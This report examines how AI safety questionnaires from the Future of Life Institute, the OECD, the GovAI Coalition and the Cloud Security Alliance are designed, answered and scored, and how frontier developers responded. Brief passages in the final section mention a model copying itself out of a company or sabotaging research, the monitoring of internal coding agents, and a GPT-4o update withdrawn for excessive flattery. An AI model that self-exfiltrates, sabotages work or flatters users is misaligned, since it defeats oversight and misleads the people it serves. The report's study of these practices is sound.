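# Safety questionnaires for AI developers: how they are answered, scored and used by the public, buyers and investors

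## What safety questionnaires are and who reads the answers

A safety questionnaire is a fixed list of questions about safety practices that one body sends to several companies that develop or sell AI. The sender, called the requester, may be a nonprofit rater, an international organisation, a city government, a corporate customer or an investor. The company that answers is the respondent. Some respondents train their own models. Some are vendors, meaning companies that sell an AI product, whether or not they built the underlying model. Many vendors are downstream developers, which build their product on another company's model. Answering is usually voluntary, though a buyer can make it a condition of the sale.

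A typical question comes from the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on leading AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute asks each company whether the flagship model it last released was the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. The company picks one of three answers:

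- yes, it released the same version;
- no, it modified the model further, and it described all the further changes in the model's documentation;
- no, it modified the model further, and the documentation does not explicitly describe the changes.

Safety test results apply to the version that the developer tested, but the developer can keep adjusting the model afterwards. The three options therefore distinguish whether the model changed after testing from whether an outsider could find that out.

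A company answers a closed question by choosing from listed options and an open question by writing free text. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that an alliance of US state and local governments wrote for its suppliers, has open questions, such as how the supplier trained the system and on what data. Leaving a question blank, or ignoring the whole questionnaire, is called non-response. The Future of Life Institute tells companies to skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer. The answers a company does give are self-reports, which are statements about itself that nobody else has checked.

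### System cards, legal reports and audits

A system card (some developers call it a model card) is the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. It may already contain much of what a requester wants to know. But the developer chooses the contents, and readers may not notice if it leaves out a whole topic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the "final say" over what goes into these documents, including what they report of outside testers' findings. With a questionnaire, the requester chooses the topics, so an omission is visible beside other companies' answers.

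A company that breaches a legal duty to report risks a penalty, while one that ignores a voluntary questionnaire risks bad publicity or a lost customer, and sometimes neither. *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a study of the GovAI FactSheet by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), notes that the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to produce technical documentation of their main design choices.

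*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines third-party auditing as an external auditor's independent examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance against established standards. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards for cloud services, separates self-reports from audits in the scheme it sets out in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. At the first level, a vendor fills in a questionnaire "without a third-party audit" and can add an automated check of the form to earn a badge. The second level is certification, which builds on international security and management standards. A questionnaire can ask whether an audit took place, but a "yes" is still a self-report until the requester sees what the auditor wrote.

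Buyers can combine all of these. GovRAMP, a US organisation that vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments, suggests that buyers request documents a provider may already have "in place of, or alongside, a questionnaire". Its list includes a model card, a completed GovAI template and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This saves the provider from filling in another form, but it means the buyer reads answers to questions that someone else chose.

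### The public, buyers and funders

Three audiences read the answers, and they can do quite different things with them.

Members of the public can use published answers to criticise AI companies. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to leave out confidential information and publishes their responses in full once grading is over. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) invites organisations to describe how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, and their reports under its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also go online. A journalist or researcher can then quote an answer against the company that gave it, or point to a missing one. Axios named the companies that had not answered the institute's survey in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If such criticism has any effect, it is indirect, through customers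 who leave, employees who object or legislators who take an interest.

Buyers can refuse to buy, or make the purchase depend on a change. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that governments buy most of their AI systems from private vendors, and that agencies must make concrete purchasing decisions while relying largely on what the vendor tells them. Private organisations also send out forms. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) requires a "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each item and asks respondents to indicate the evidence behind their answers. Buyers often get restricted answers, which a company shows only to named readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The effect of a refusal depends on the buyer, and a large developer may lose almost nothing if a small city turns down its product.

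Funders are those who supply capital or grants, including venture funds, the institutions that invest in those funds, shareholders and grantmakers. They can refuse to invest, or charge more for their capital. A lender charges more by raising the interest rate, and an equity investor by demanding a larger share of the company for the same money. A grantmaker can withhold the grant or attach conditions. Funders ask their questions during due diligence, the enquiries that a buyer or investor makes before committing money. Tomei and colleagues observe that investors give a company's strengths and opportunities as much weight as its risks, and investors usually begin these enquiries hoping to do the deal.

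The audiences overlap, since buyers and funders can read whatever the public can. Respondents also don't always know who will read their answers. The GovAI Coalition's registry of completed FactSheets includes some that are public and some with restricted access. In an earlier version of the form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the Coalition told vendors that their answers "may be made publicly available". A vendor that fills in the form for one city's procurement office has to allow for competitors and reporters reading it too.

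### Information asymmetry

All of these readers know less about the model than the company does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows which tests it ran, which it skipped and how the model behaved, while a city choosing a chatbot for its housing office knows little more than what the salesperson said. If the city cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, it has no reason to pay the careful one more, and that vendor earns nothing from the money it spent on testing.

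A questionnaire is an easy way to get some of those facts from vendors, but the people who receive the answers must also be able to judge them. Kuehnert and colleagues list governments' limited technical expertise, the complexity of modern AI systems and vendors' claims of corporate secrecy among the barriers to oversight. A truthful answer about red teaming (testing in which people act as attackers) is of little use to an office where nobody can tell a thorough exercise from a token one.

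### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues think that standard disclosures could help individual buyers and would also let markets put a price on AI risk, which would push developers towards safety. They describe four mechanisms. Insurers can charge a careless company a higher premium or refuse to cover a particular hazard. Auditors can confirm what a company claims about itself. Large buyers can set conditions that every supplier must meet, as the US military does with its contractors. Investors can use due diligence to steer capital towards companies that look less risky.

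Each of these actors needs information in a form that lets them compare companies. The paper therefore proposes items for all developers to disclose in the same way, including the sources of training data, quarterly spending on computing for safety work and for each stage of training, and the results of adversarial tests. A questionnaire is an obvious way to collect this information, though the paper does not prescribe one.

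The reasoning rests on a formula for what a risky investment is worth to a particular investor:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the expected return, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The standard deviation σ(X) measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. For example, an investor with λ = 1 would value a hypothetical stake with an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $40 million at $60 million.

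Tomei and colleagues then let the aversion to risk vary with information asymmetry, I:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's aversion under full transparency, and s sets how strongly ignorance changes that aversion and in which direction. If s is positive, investors who know less are more cautious. In the invented case, s = 0.5 and I = 1 raise λ from 1 to about 1.65, so the stake is worth only $34 million to the investor and a sound company may not get funded. A negative s makes less informed investors bolder. With s = −0.5, λ falls to about 0.61 and the value rises to $76 million, so the investor overpays for a risk it has not understood. Disclosure lowers I and moves the value back towards $60 million in both cases.

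The paper then argues that a company that can show it has reduced its risk should attract capital on better terms and win more contracts, and that its rivals should then copy it. It calculates that 1% of the money in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds would come to about $330 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, allocated $46 million to the field in 2023. These figures show how much money investors hold, but give no reason to expect that they will move any given part of it.

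Tomei and colleagues want market mechanisms to work alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. They concede that σ(X) may miss fines, lawsuits and ethical breaches, and that simple common metrics may not capture the details of each risk. They worry about "safety washing" in AI, similar to the superficial compliance that inconsistent metrics encouraged in environmental, social and governance investing. They would also ask less of small companies, because heavy disclosure duties could wipe out a startup's margin.

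The paper's formulas restate its argument but do not test it. The paper plots its curve for s = 0.5 and s = −0.5 without estimating s from investors' behaviour. The model also does not account for false answers, which could leave investors feeling informed when they know no more than before.

A deeper objection is that the harm may fall on people other than the investor or buyer. E(X) counts the investor's private return, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out externalities, meaning costs to people outside the deal, unless someone explicitly adds them. Similarly, a firm that buys a coding assistant will ask whether it could leak the firm's source code, because a leak would hurt the firm. But the firm loses nothing if a stranger uses the same underlying model to attack a hospital, so it has little reason to ask about that risk. Even with perfect information, it would have little reason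 to pay more for a model that resists such use.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, investors pressed BP to disclose more about its liabilities and risks, which Tomei and colleagues present as an example of effective due diligence. But BP had to pay $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion. Investors had a stake in the damage largely because BP was legally liable for it, and they acted only after the spill. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that markets will price in harm to outsiders where liability makes it a cost to the company. For AI, Tomei and colleagues list uncertainty in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as one of the obstacles to insurance.

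Government buyers are a partial exception, since public servants remain accountable for decisions shaped by the systems they buy. They answer to the residents a system affects, but probably not to people the same model harms elsewhere. A rater such as the Future of Life Institute has no purchase at stake and can ask about catastrophic risks that a buyer would skip, but it can only respond to a bad answer by publishing it.

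### The main questionnaires

Some requesters score the answers they receive. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, grade companies using 37 indicators, each an item on which a rater judges a company. Scorers may also follow a rubric, a set of written rules for which score each answer earns. Four questionnaires with published forms are the institute's survey, the current edition of the OECD's form (*Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*), the GovAI FactSheet and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025).

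| Questionnaire | Requester | Respondents | Questions | Who sees the answers | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index survey | Future of Life Institute | The nine AI companies it grades | 34, mostly multiple choice | Anyone | Yes: seven reviewers weigh the answers with other evidence and give letter grades |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, version 2.0 | OECD | Model developers, application developers and organisations that put AI to use | 31 numbered questions with follow-ups, mostly tick-box | Anyone | No grades; the OECD analyses the reports together |
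| AI FactSheet | GovAI Coalition | Vendors to US state and local governments | 23, all open | Anyone for some FactSheets, named readers for others | No; the coalition mainly checks that answers are complete |
| AI-CAIQ | Cloud Security Alliance | Providers of AI services | Self-assessment questions matched to a list of security controls | Users of the alliance's registry, if the vendor submits the form | No grades; an optional automated check earns a badge |

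## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Readers can compare two companies' answers only if both companies read the question the same way and answered in the same form. That depends largely on what the requester decides before sending the questionnaire. It must choose whether to ask about the company or one named model, whether to offer set options or free text, what evidence to demand, what a company should do with a question it can't or won't answer, and how often to ask again. The Hiroshima framework is a useful case because the OECD launched it with free-text questions and replaced many of them with tick-boxes 15 months later.

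### The OECD framework and its first reports

The framework follows the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that G7 ministers adopted in December 2023. The code lists 11 actions, and the OECD's questions about them fall into seven sections:

1. risk identification and evaluation, including testing and incident reports;
2. risk management and information security, including privacy and copyright;
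3. transparency reporting, on what the organisation publishes about its systems;
4. organisational governance and incident management;
5. content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show users that they are dealing with AI or with something AI made;
6. research and investment in AI safety;
7. human and global interests, such as digital literacy and projects for public benefit.

The OECD tested a draft of its reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) on 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework launched in February 2025. The first full form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions. Many begin "Does your organization", but only one has a yes/no field,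 and the other 38 have free-text boxes. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

Published counts of first-round reports differ because organisations could report at any time. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 reports at the beginning of May 2025, and a twentieth followed on 28 May. The dates in the OECD's *Browse Reports* put the total at 24 on 18 November and 25 on 29 December. The OECD now describes its September 2025 analysis as covering 25 reports, but the abstract says 20, and the other five were published after the analysis.

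That analysis is *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). An OECD press release (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for risks, and that larger technology firms tended to be further ahead, particularly on risks to society as a whole. Apart from some large firms, few organisations used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD summary of the first 19 reports, found that companies serving consumers frequently publish documents such as model cards, while those selling to businesses often share such information privately with clients. All these findings come from what organisations volunteered about themselves, so they may make the industry look better than it is.

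*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is an outside assessment published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit. It draws on a review of the 24 reports available in late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews. Of the 24 organizations that had submitted reports, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

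Bogen and colleagues praised the framework for attracting such a mixture of organisations, and thought that filling in the form helped companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. But they found most answers too general to verify. Companies described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The assessment has ties to some of the companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings. One author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication.

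### The company or one model

The OECD asks about the organisation, an approach that suits questions such as who on the board oversees AI risk or whether staff receive training. The answers can stay accurate when a new model replaces an old one, and firms that have never trained a model can also take part. But a company can describe a sound testing policy without revealing whether it followed that policy for its latest release.

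Respondents to the first version were unsure what to describe. Bogen and colleagues classed 13 of the 24 reports as company-wide, 10 as a mixture of company policy and documentation of particular models, and one as mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI systems and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use them. As a result, one organisation's answer on testing may describe a general policy while another's describes a single product.

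Questions about a named model produce answers that are easier to check. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers how Anthropic acquired the data for its model. The answer quotes the Claude 4 system card, where a reader can find the passage. But a developer has to answer again whenever it releases a new model, and the question is barely relevant to a consultancy or hospital that uses another company's model.

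In version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, respondents first state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers. The OECD marks each question with the roles it is meant for, but 21 of the 31 numbered questions are meant for all three, and only one, about the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. A company can also claim several roles, so if a large firm trains models, sells applications and uses both internally, readers still can't tell which activity an answer describes.

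The new form also doesn't make clear whether answers should describe the company or a particular model. It has a question about what information an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products", so a developer with one thoroughly documented model and several undocumented ones can truthfully tick every box. A requester could avoid this by asking about the company's general policy and then about the last model the company applied it to.

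### Open and closed questions

An open question lets a company describe a practice that the requester had not thought of, and the level of detail can show how well the company understands the problem. It also lets the company evade the question. The first version of the HAIP questionnaire asked how organisations classify AI risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a scorecard of capability levels, under which models scoring "High" require safeguards. Anthropic's answer, in its report of the same title (2025), only names a section of its website. Anthropic may have had an equally detailed system, but readers could not compare the two systems from these reports.

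Free text is also hard to count, since somebody has to decide whether each paragraph amounts to a yes. In its early summary, the OECD wrote that "most", "some" or "several" organisations followed a practice, without giving numbers. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributed the wide variance in answers partly to the unstructured form. Participants asked the OECD for drop-down menus and other structured options, which would also make reporting easier.

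The OECD had used such options before. Its 2024 pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had some lists to tick and many yes/no questions that each led to a box for details. One asked whether testing took place in secure environments. The 2025 version turned this into an open question, and version 2.0 turned it into a list:

| | Version of February 2025 | Version 2.0 of May 2026 |
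|---|---|---|
| Question | "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" | "What security measures are used in testing AI systems?" |
| How the company answers | Free text | Ticks any of 15 measures, "other" or "not applicable", and can name the team in charge |
| What a reader can count | Nothing, until someone sorts the answers into categories | For example, how many respondents report restricting internet access from the test environment |
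| What a company can leave out | Anything | When it uses each measure, for which models, and whether the measure worked |

The new list lets readers count how many respondents report using a safeguard, for instance 20 of 35. But the older wording, which included "when" and "if at all", encouraged companies to disclose that they ran some tests outside a secure environment. Version 2.0 asks respondents to tick whatever applies to "any AI technologies" they develop or deploy, so a company that isolates every test can give the same answer as one that isolated a single product last year.

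An empty box is also hard to interpret, because the OECD lets respondents fill in this list in as much detail as they consider appropriate, or describe their approach in general terms under "other". A company that leaves the box for internet restrictions empty may still have them. Counts from the list will therefore measure how many companies claimed a safeguard, which could be more or fewer than the number that have it.

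All 15 options are also things a careful company would want to claim, so a respondent can tell from the list what a good answer looks like. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's question about whether a developer changed its model after final testing has three possible answers, one of them plainly unflattering, and a company can choose only one. In its survey instructions, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also asked for the option that best fitted "current practices", which rules out plans. The OECD could learn more from its own list by asking whether a company uses each measure for all models, some models or none.

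A question should ask only one thing, whatever its format. The first version asked in a single box whether the organisation used risk metrics and with what caveats, whether various groups could report vulnerabilities, and whether it rewarded people who did. Version 2.0 separates most of these questions but combines two others. It asks whether an organisation publishes documentation on its systems and whether non-technical readers can understand it, but allows only one answer of "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A company whose documentation only engineers can follow cannot answer accurately.

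Version 2.0 still has many open questions, but some are more specific than before. The first version asked companies to describe the testing that showed a model was fit to leave development. The new one asks who decides whether to deploy, what evidence that person needs, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place. Readers can now easily see when an answer omits the decision-maker. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions, adding follow-ups of this kind and providing short examples of good answers.

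Requesters can also improve open answers without rewriting the form. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide to the framework that explains the intent of each question and what an answer should contain. Such a guide helps most when all respondents use it, but this one is in Japanese.

### What evidence to demand

Evidence makes a false answer riskier for the company and gives the reader something to check. But it takes time to assemble, which can discourage small companies, and some of it is confidential. The OECD publishes everything it receives and tells respondents to leave out proprietary information, so a company may be unable to submit its best evidence about a security measure. A buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement can ask for more.

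The first version required respondents to declare that their answers were accurate and had a box for supporting documents. Version 2.0 asks for several links, including ones to privacy policies, information on training data and instructions for reporting a vulnerability. Most questions also have a field for the tools or metrics that the organisation uses, which respondents can pick from an OECD catalogue. They don't have to give the results, so a developer could name a standard test of how often its model produces dangerous instructions without saying how often it did.

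Developers can use links to support their answers or to replace them. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the reports relied heavily on links, and that large firms did so more than small ones, which had less published material to point to. Most of Anthropic's answers in April 2025 were directions to its online *Transparency Hub*. The company has since revised the hub, which carried the note "Last updated July 23, 2026", so anyone who follows those directions now reaches later text and cannot easily tell what the company was reporting in April 2025.

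Linking saves a company from maintaining several accounts of the same policy, which may become inconsistent. Still, Bogen and colleagues would prefer that respondents copy text into the form and add a short explanation to any link. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what they found. Keeping a dated copy of each linked page would solve the problem of changing text, but the text could still be vague.

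### "Not applicable" and "prefer not to answer"

A company may leave a question blank because the question does not apply to its business, or because the company does not follow the practice, does not know the answer, or would rather not say. These reasons mean very different things, but a reader cannot tell from a blank answer which one applies.

A "not applicable" box shows which questions do not fit a company, provided companies use it honestly. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm, marked several sections of the first form this way, saying it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Many questions in version 2.0 now have such a box. On the OECD's cybersecurity questions, respondents can also tick that they have delegated the responsibility by contract to a model or infrastructure provider, so the reader knows that someone is supposed to be doing the work. A question on controls for AI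 agents (systems that act with some autonomy) offers "Not currently implemented", which is equally useful.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question and has no "prefer not to answer" option. This prevents companies from skipping awkward topics, but a company that wants to hide something can still tick "not applicable" or give a noncommittal answer. The list of security measures makes this more likely because it has no option for a company that tests its systems without any of them.

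If a form offered an explicit option to refuse, some companies that now give a partial answer would choose it because it is easier, and lawyers might routinely recommend it. On a public form, however, readers can still learn something from a refusal. A requester could limit the loss of information by asking for a reason, such as security, a customer's confidentiality or a pending legal case. For questions about dangerous capabilities, an explicit refusal seems better than a meaningless "not applicable".

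### How often to ask again

Frequent updates keep answers close to the current models but take up respondents' time, and a company that has to report every month will probably start copying its last report. The OECD accepts reports at any time and requires a new one at least every 12 months. An annual cycle produces a regular series, although a developer may release several models between reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest asking for an update after a major change instead, such as a large jump in capability, a new kind of deployment or a serious incident. This would keep reports current, but companies would report at different times and would have to judge for themselves what counts as major.

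The yearly rule has been applied loosely. Microsoft and OpenAI both published reports in April 2025, and their next ones are scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, at least 14 months later. The OECD says only that it may remove organisations that miss the deadline from its showcase of participants.

More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new form when it came out, according to the OECD (2026). Its list of reports had 35 entries for 2026 by 19 November, 31 of them dated 2 October, which brought the total since the launch to 60. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The newcomers include the Canadian developer Cohere and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Of the 55 organisations the OECD named as having pledged, 20 were on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged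 but had no 2026 report there. The four reports from the fourth quarter missed the OECD's 1 September 2026 cut-off for its next analytical review.

A new version of the form also makes answers harder to compare across years. If a company described one safeguard in 2025 and ticked six in 2026, it may have improved its testing, or the new form may have included boxes for practices it already had. Participants in the first round wanted the OECD to update the questions every year to keep pace with the technology. Bogen and colleagues propose a stable core of questions and replaceable modules, which would let readers compare at least the core answers over time. The questions on AI agents in version 2.0, for example, could have been a module.

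### Why the OECD does not grade the answers

In a press release on version 2.0, the OECD (2026) promised "comparable information" on companies' AI practices, but it leaves readers to make the comparisons. Its staff check that a respondent comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD also warns that it does not verify reports before publication, and that being listed does not mean an organisation has been endorsed or certified as following the code.

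The framework's purpose partly explains this. G7 governments asked the OECD to monitor how organisations apply a voluntary code and to help good practice spread, neither of which requires a ranking. A grade would also imply that someone had checked the answers, and the OECD would need access to companies' internal records to check them properly. The respondents are also hard to place on one scale because they range from OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea.

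Companies can decline to take part, and scoring may discourage them. In interviews that Bogen and colleagues cite, participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. But Bogen and colleagues also point out that if outsiders can't tell strong practices from weak ones, a company with strong practices gains little by reporting, and companies with weak ones have reason to resist any change that would expose them.

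The OECD's one sanction for substance is to remove an organisation from the showcase, either for giving information the organisation did not believe to be accurate or for acting inconsistently with its report. But the staff do not check content, so a journalist, competitor or employee would probably have to discover the discrepancy first.

### One stock of questions for different users

The OECD varies its questions by the respondent's role. Another approach is to keep one large set of questions and select from it according to who needs the answer. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) built such a set at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and describe it in *Responsible AI Question Bank*.

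To build the question bank, the researchers reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five, from the US, EU, Canadian and New South Wales governments and from Microsoft. These contained 382 questions. The researchers merged those on similar topics, which left 293, and sorted them under Australia's eight AI ethics principles. In 2023 they tested a selection in interviews with the teams behind eight AI projects and revised the bank in response. They then checked the EU's AI Act and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for requirements they had missed, adding 10 questions from the Act and 22 from the standard. The finished bank has 245 questions.

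Each question belongs to one of three levels. Executives get broad questions, such as whether all users can understand what a system produces. On the same subject, managers get a more specific question about whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and practitioners get a still more detailed one about whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. Each question also has a label showing the development stage at which to ask it. Lee and colleagues later selected 42 of the questions for a framework aimed at investors.

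The links between levels help reveal contradictions in a way that a flat list cannot, such as when an executive says that users can understand the system but the engineers never considered interpretability. Two requesters who pick the same question from the bank can also compare the answers they get. But with 245 questions to choose from, they could often pick different ones and gain little from sharing a source. The bank has 57 questions on accountability and only four on contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge an AI system's decision.

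Most of the questions are yes-or-no, and Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which the required document or process exists but is poor. They therefore want respondents to supply evidence, and suggest using answers to the detailed questions as a crude measure of answers to the broad ones. Their study leaves the measurement of quality largely to later work, and someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports each "yes".

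## How frontier developers answer a public questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's survey includes options that few companies would want to choose, such as "No policy" and "None of the above". The institute publishes the answers side by side, so readers can compare how several leading developers responded.

The institute emailed its latest survey on 20 April 2026 and passed the results to its reviewers on 3 June, which gave companies about six weeks at most. The questions concern matters on which companies publish little, and they fall into four parts:

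- whistleblowing (16 questions), on which safety concerns staff can report, to whom, and with what protection from retaliation;
- external testing before release (seven), on who tested the model, how much access they had and whether they could publish their findings;
- internal deployment (three), on the tests and safeguards a company requires before its own staff use a new model widely;
- safety practices, frameworks and teams (nine), including the company's safety framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

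That makes 35 questions, which matches the count in the institute's report. The form's introduction still gives the total as 34, apparently because the institute added a question about the independence of outside testers and did not update it.

### Who answered

The number of respondents rose from three in summer 2025 to five that winter, and stayed at five in 2026, when the institute added a ninth company.

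| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | No answer |
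| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No answer | No answer |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No answer |
| **Total** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

The summer 2025 entries come from the Future of Life Institute's own list of responses, and Fortune (2025) also reported that five of the eight developers answered in winter. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI failed to answer for the first time.

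The Future of Life Institute does not report a reason for any of the four missing responses in 2026. In its winter edition, it had urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey, and only Meta then did. Public pressure may have helped, but Meta had also reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and the institute noticed a greater emphasis on catastrophic risk afterwards. The institute's 2026 report cites news coverage that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. Such an instruction might discourage a company from answering a foreign rater, but the institute does not connect the two.

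xAI's silence cost readers some unusually specific information. In summer 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had three people on AI safety engineering and one on product safety. It also said that it had no written policy of notifying authorities about an unacceptably dangerous model, and that it was still working on a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable. Without a 2026 response, nobody outside the company can tell from the survey whether any of this has changed.

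The five companies that answered also took the top five places in the 2026 index. Answering may not have raised their grades much, since participation is only one of 37 indicators and companies with more to show are probably more willing to respond.

### Listed options and the comments beside them

Closed questions make some answers easy to compare. The institute asked whether each company had commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai chose "no", while the other four chose "yes" and named at least one tester.

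The four "yes" answers differ more than they seem to, however. The question defines an independent organisation as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. In a follow-up, OpenAI listed only three testers as having no financial ties: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. But OpenAI said METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5, the model in question, because of limited capacity. That leaves two government bodies that clearly meet the definition, although OpenAI named several other testers.

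Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. Meta named eight organisations and left the follow-up question about ties blank. On a strict reading of the question, a company that pays all its testers should have answered "no". That reading would be harsh, since financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but a looser one lets "yes" cover everything from a government institute to a paid contractor.

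Companies could comment on many of their answers, and some comments cast doubt on the option they had chosen. Google DeepMind, for example, answered that it had modified its latest flagship model after the final safety evaluations and had described all the changes in the documentation. In its comment, it acknowledged that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called "very minor". It justified its choice by pointing to a fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship, but it answered several other questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For that model, the third option, that the documentation does not explicitly describe the modifications, seems more accurate.

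The institute asked OpenAI whether its whistleblowing policy explicitly protects disclosures to external parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest option. But its note refers only to disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws or regulations, so an employee who wanted to approach a journalist could not rely on it.

When the institute asked what outside testers may do with their findings, OpenAI ticked five of the seven options, which range from publishing without the company's approval to keeping the findings internal. According to OpenAI's explanation, the most generous option applies only to tests run after a model's release. The question was about testing before release, and those results fall under a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval. Counting ticks alone would therefore overestimate how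 freely testers can publish. OpenAI did not tick the option of committing in advance to reproduce an outside report without redactions, but it cited METR's statement that OpenAI's review had not led METR to change its conclusions.

Sometimes it is also unclear which policy a company's answer describes. Anthropic said that it has a public whistleblowing policy and linked to one on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It added that it has a broader internal policy covering breaches of law, company policies and standards. Readers can check the company's later answers on reporting channels and protections against the public policy, but they cannot tell which of those answers depend on the internal one.

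### "Other" and free text

A company can choose "other" because none of the options fits, or because the one that fits looks bad. OpenAI chose "other" when asked what safety testing it requires before broad internal deployment, where many teams can use a model for normal work. The listed options ranged from no formal requirements to the same standard as for public release.

OpenAI replied with two paragraphs. It explained that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous even inside the company, for instance if it copied itself elsewhere or sabotaged research. It also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents and can see their full reasoning. OpenAI's reply covered what happens once staff are using a model, but did not say which tests a model has to pass first.

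Long answers can also make it harder to see what is missing. The institute listed five emergency measures and asked companies to tick those they had in place:

- a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours;
- a tested ability to tighten its safeguards or restrict its functions quickly;
- at least one live emergency drill in the past year;
- a written response plan with a named commander and staff on duty around the clock;
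- a 24-hour line of communication with relevant government agencies.

OpenAI ticked "other" and wrote that it could do the first two and had formal response plans. It mentioned neither a live drill nor a 24-hour line to government. Most of the text matches OpenAI's summer 2025 submission. In both versions, OpenAI cites its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. It dated the withdrawal "within the last year" in 2025 and "last year" in 2026, so the example may no longer meet the requirement for a successful test in the past 12 months.

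Free-text answers also let companies add favourable material beyond what they were asked for. When asked whether it had a plan to keep AGI safe, OpenAI mentioned its foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and to technical solutions for AI resilience. It used the last box, meant for clarifications and further information about policies, to describe grants for mental health research and its proposals for economic policy. The other four companies appear to have left that box blank.

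Even the number of "other" answers is unreliable. OpenAI noted beside one reply that the form had selected "other" automatically because the company had typed in the text box. Anyone analysing the survey therefore has to read the comments, which removes much of the convenience of closed questions.

### Links and unchanged answers

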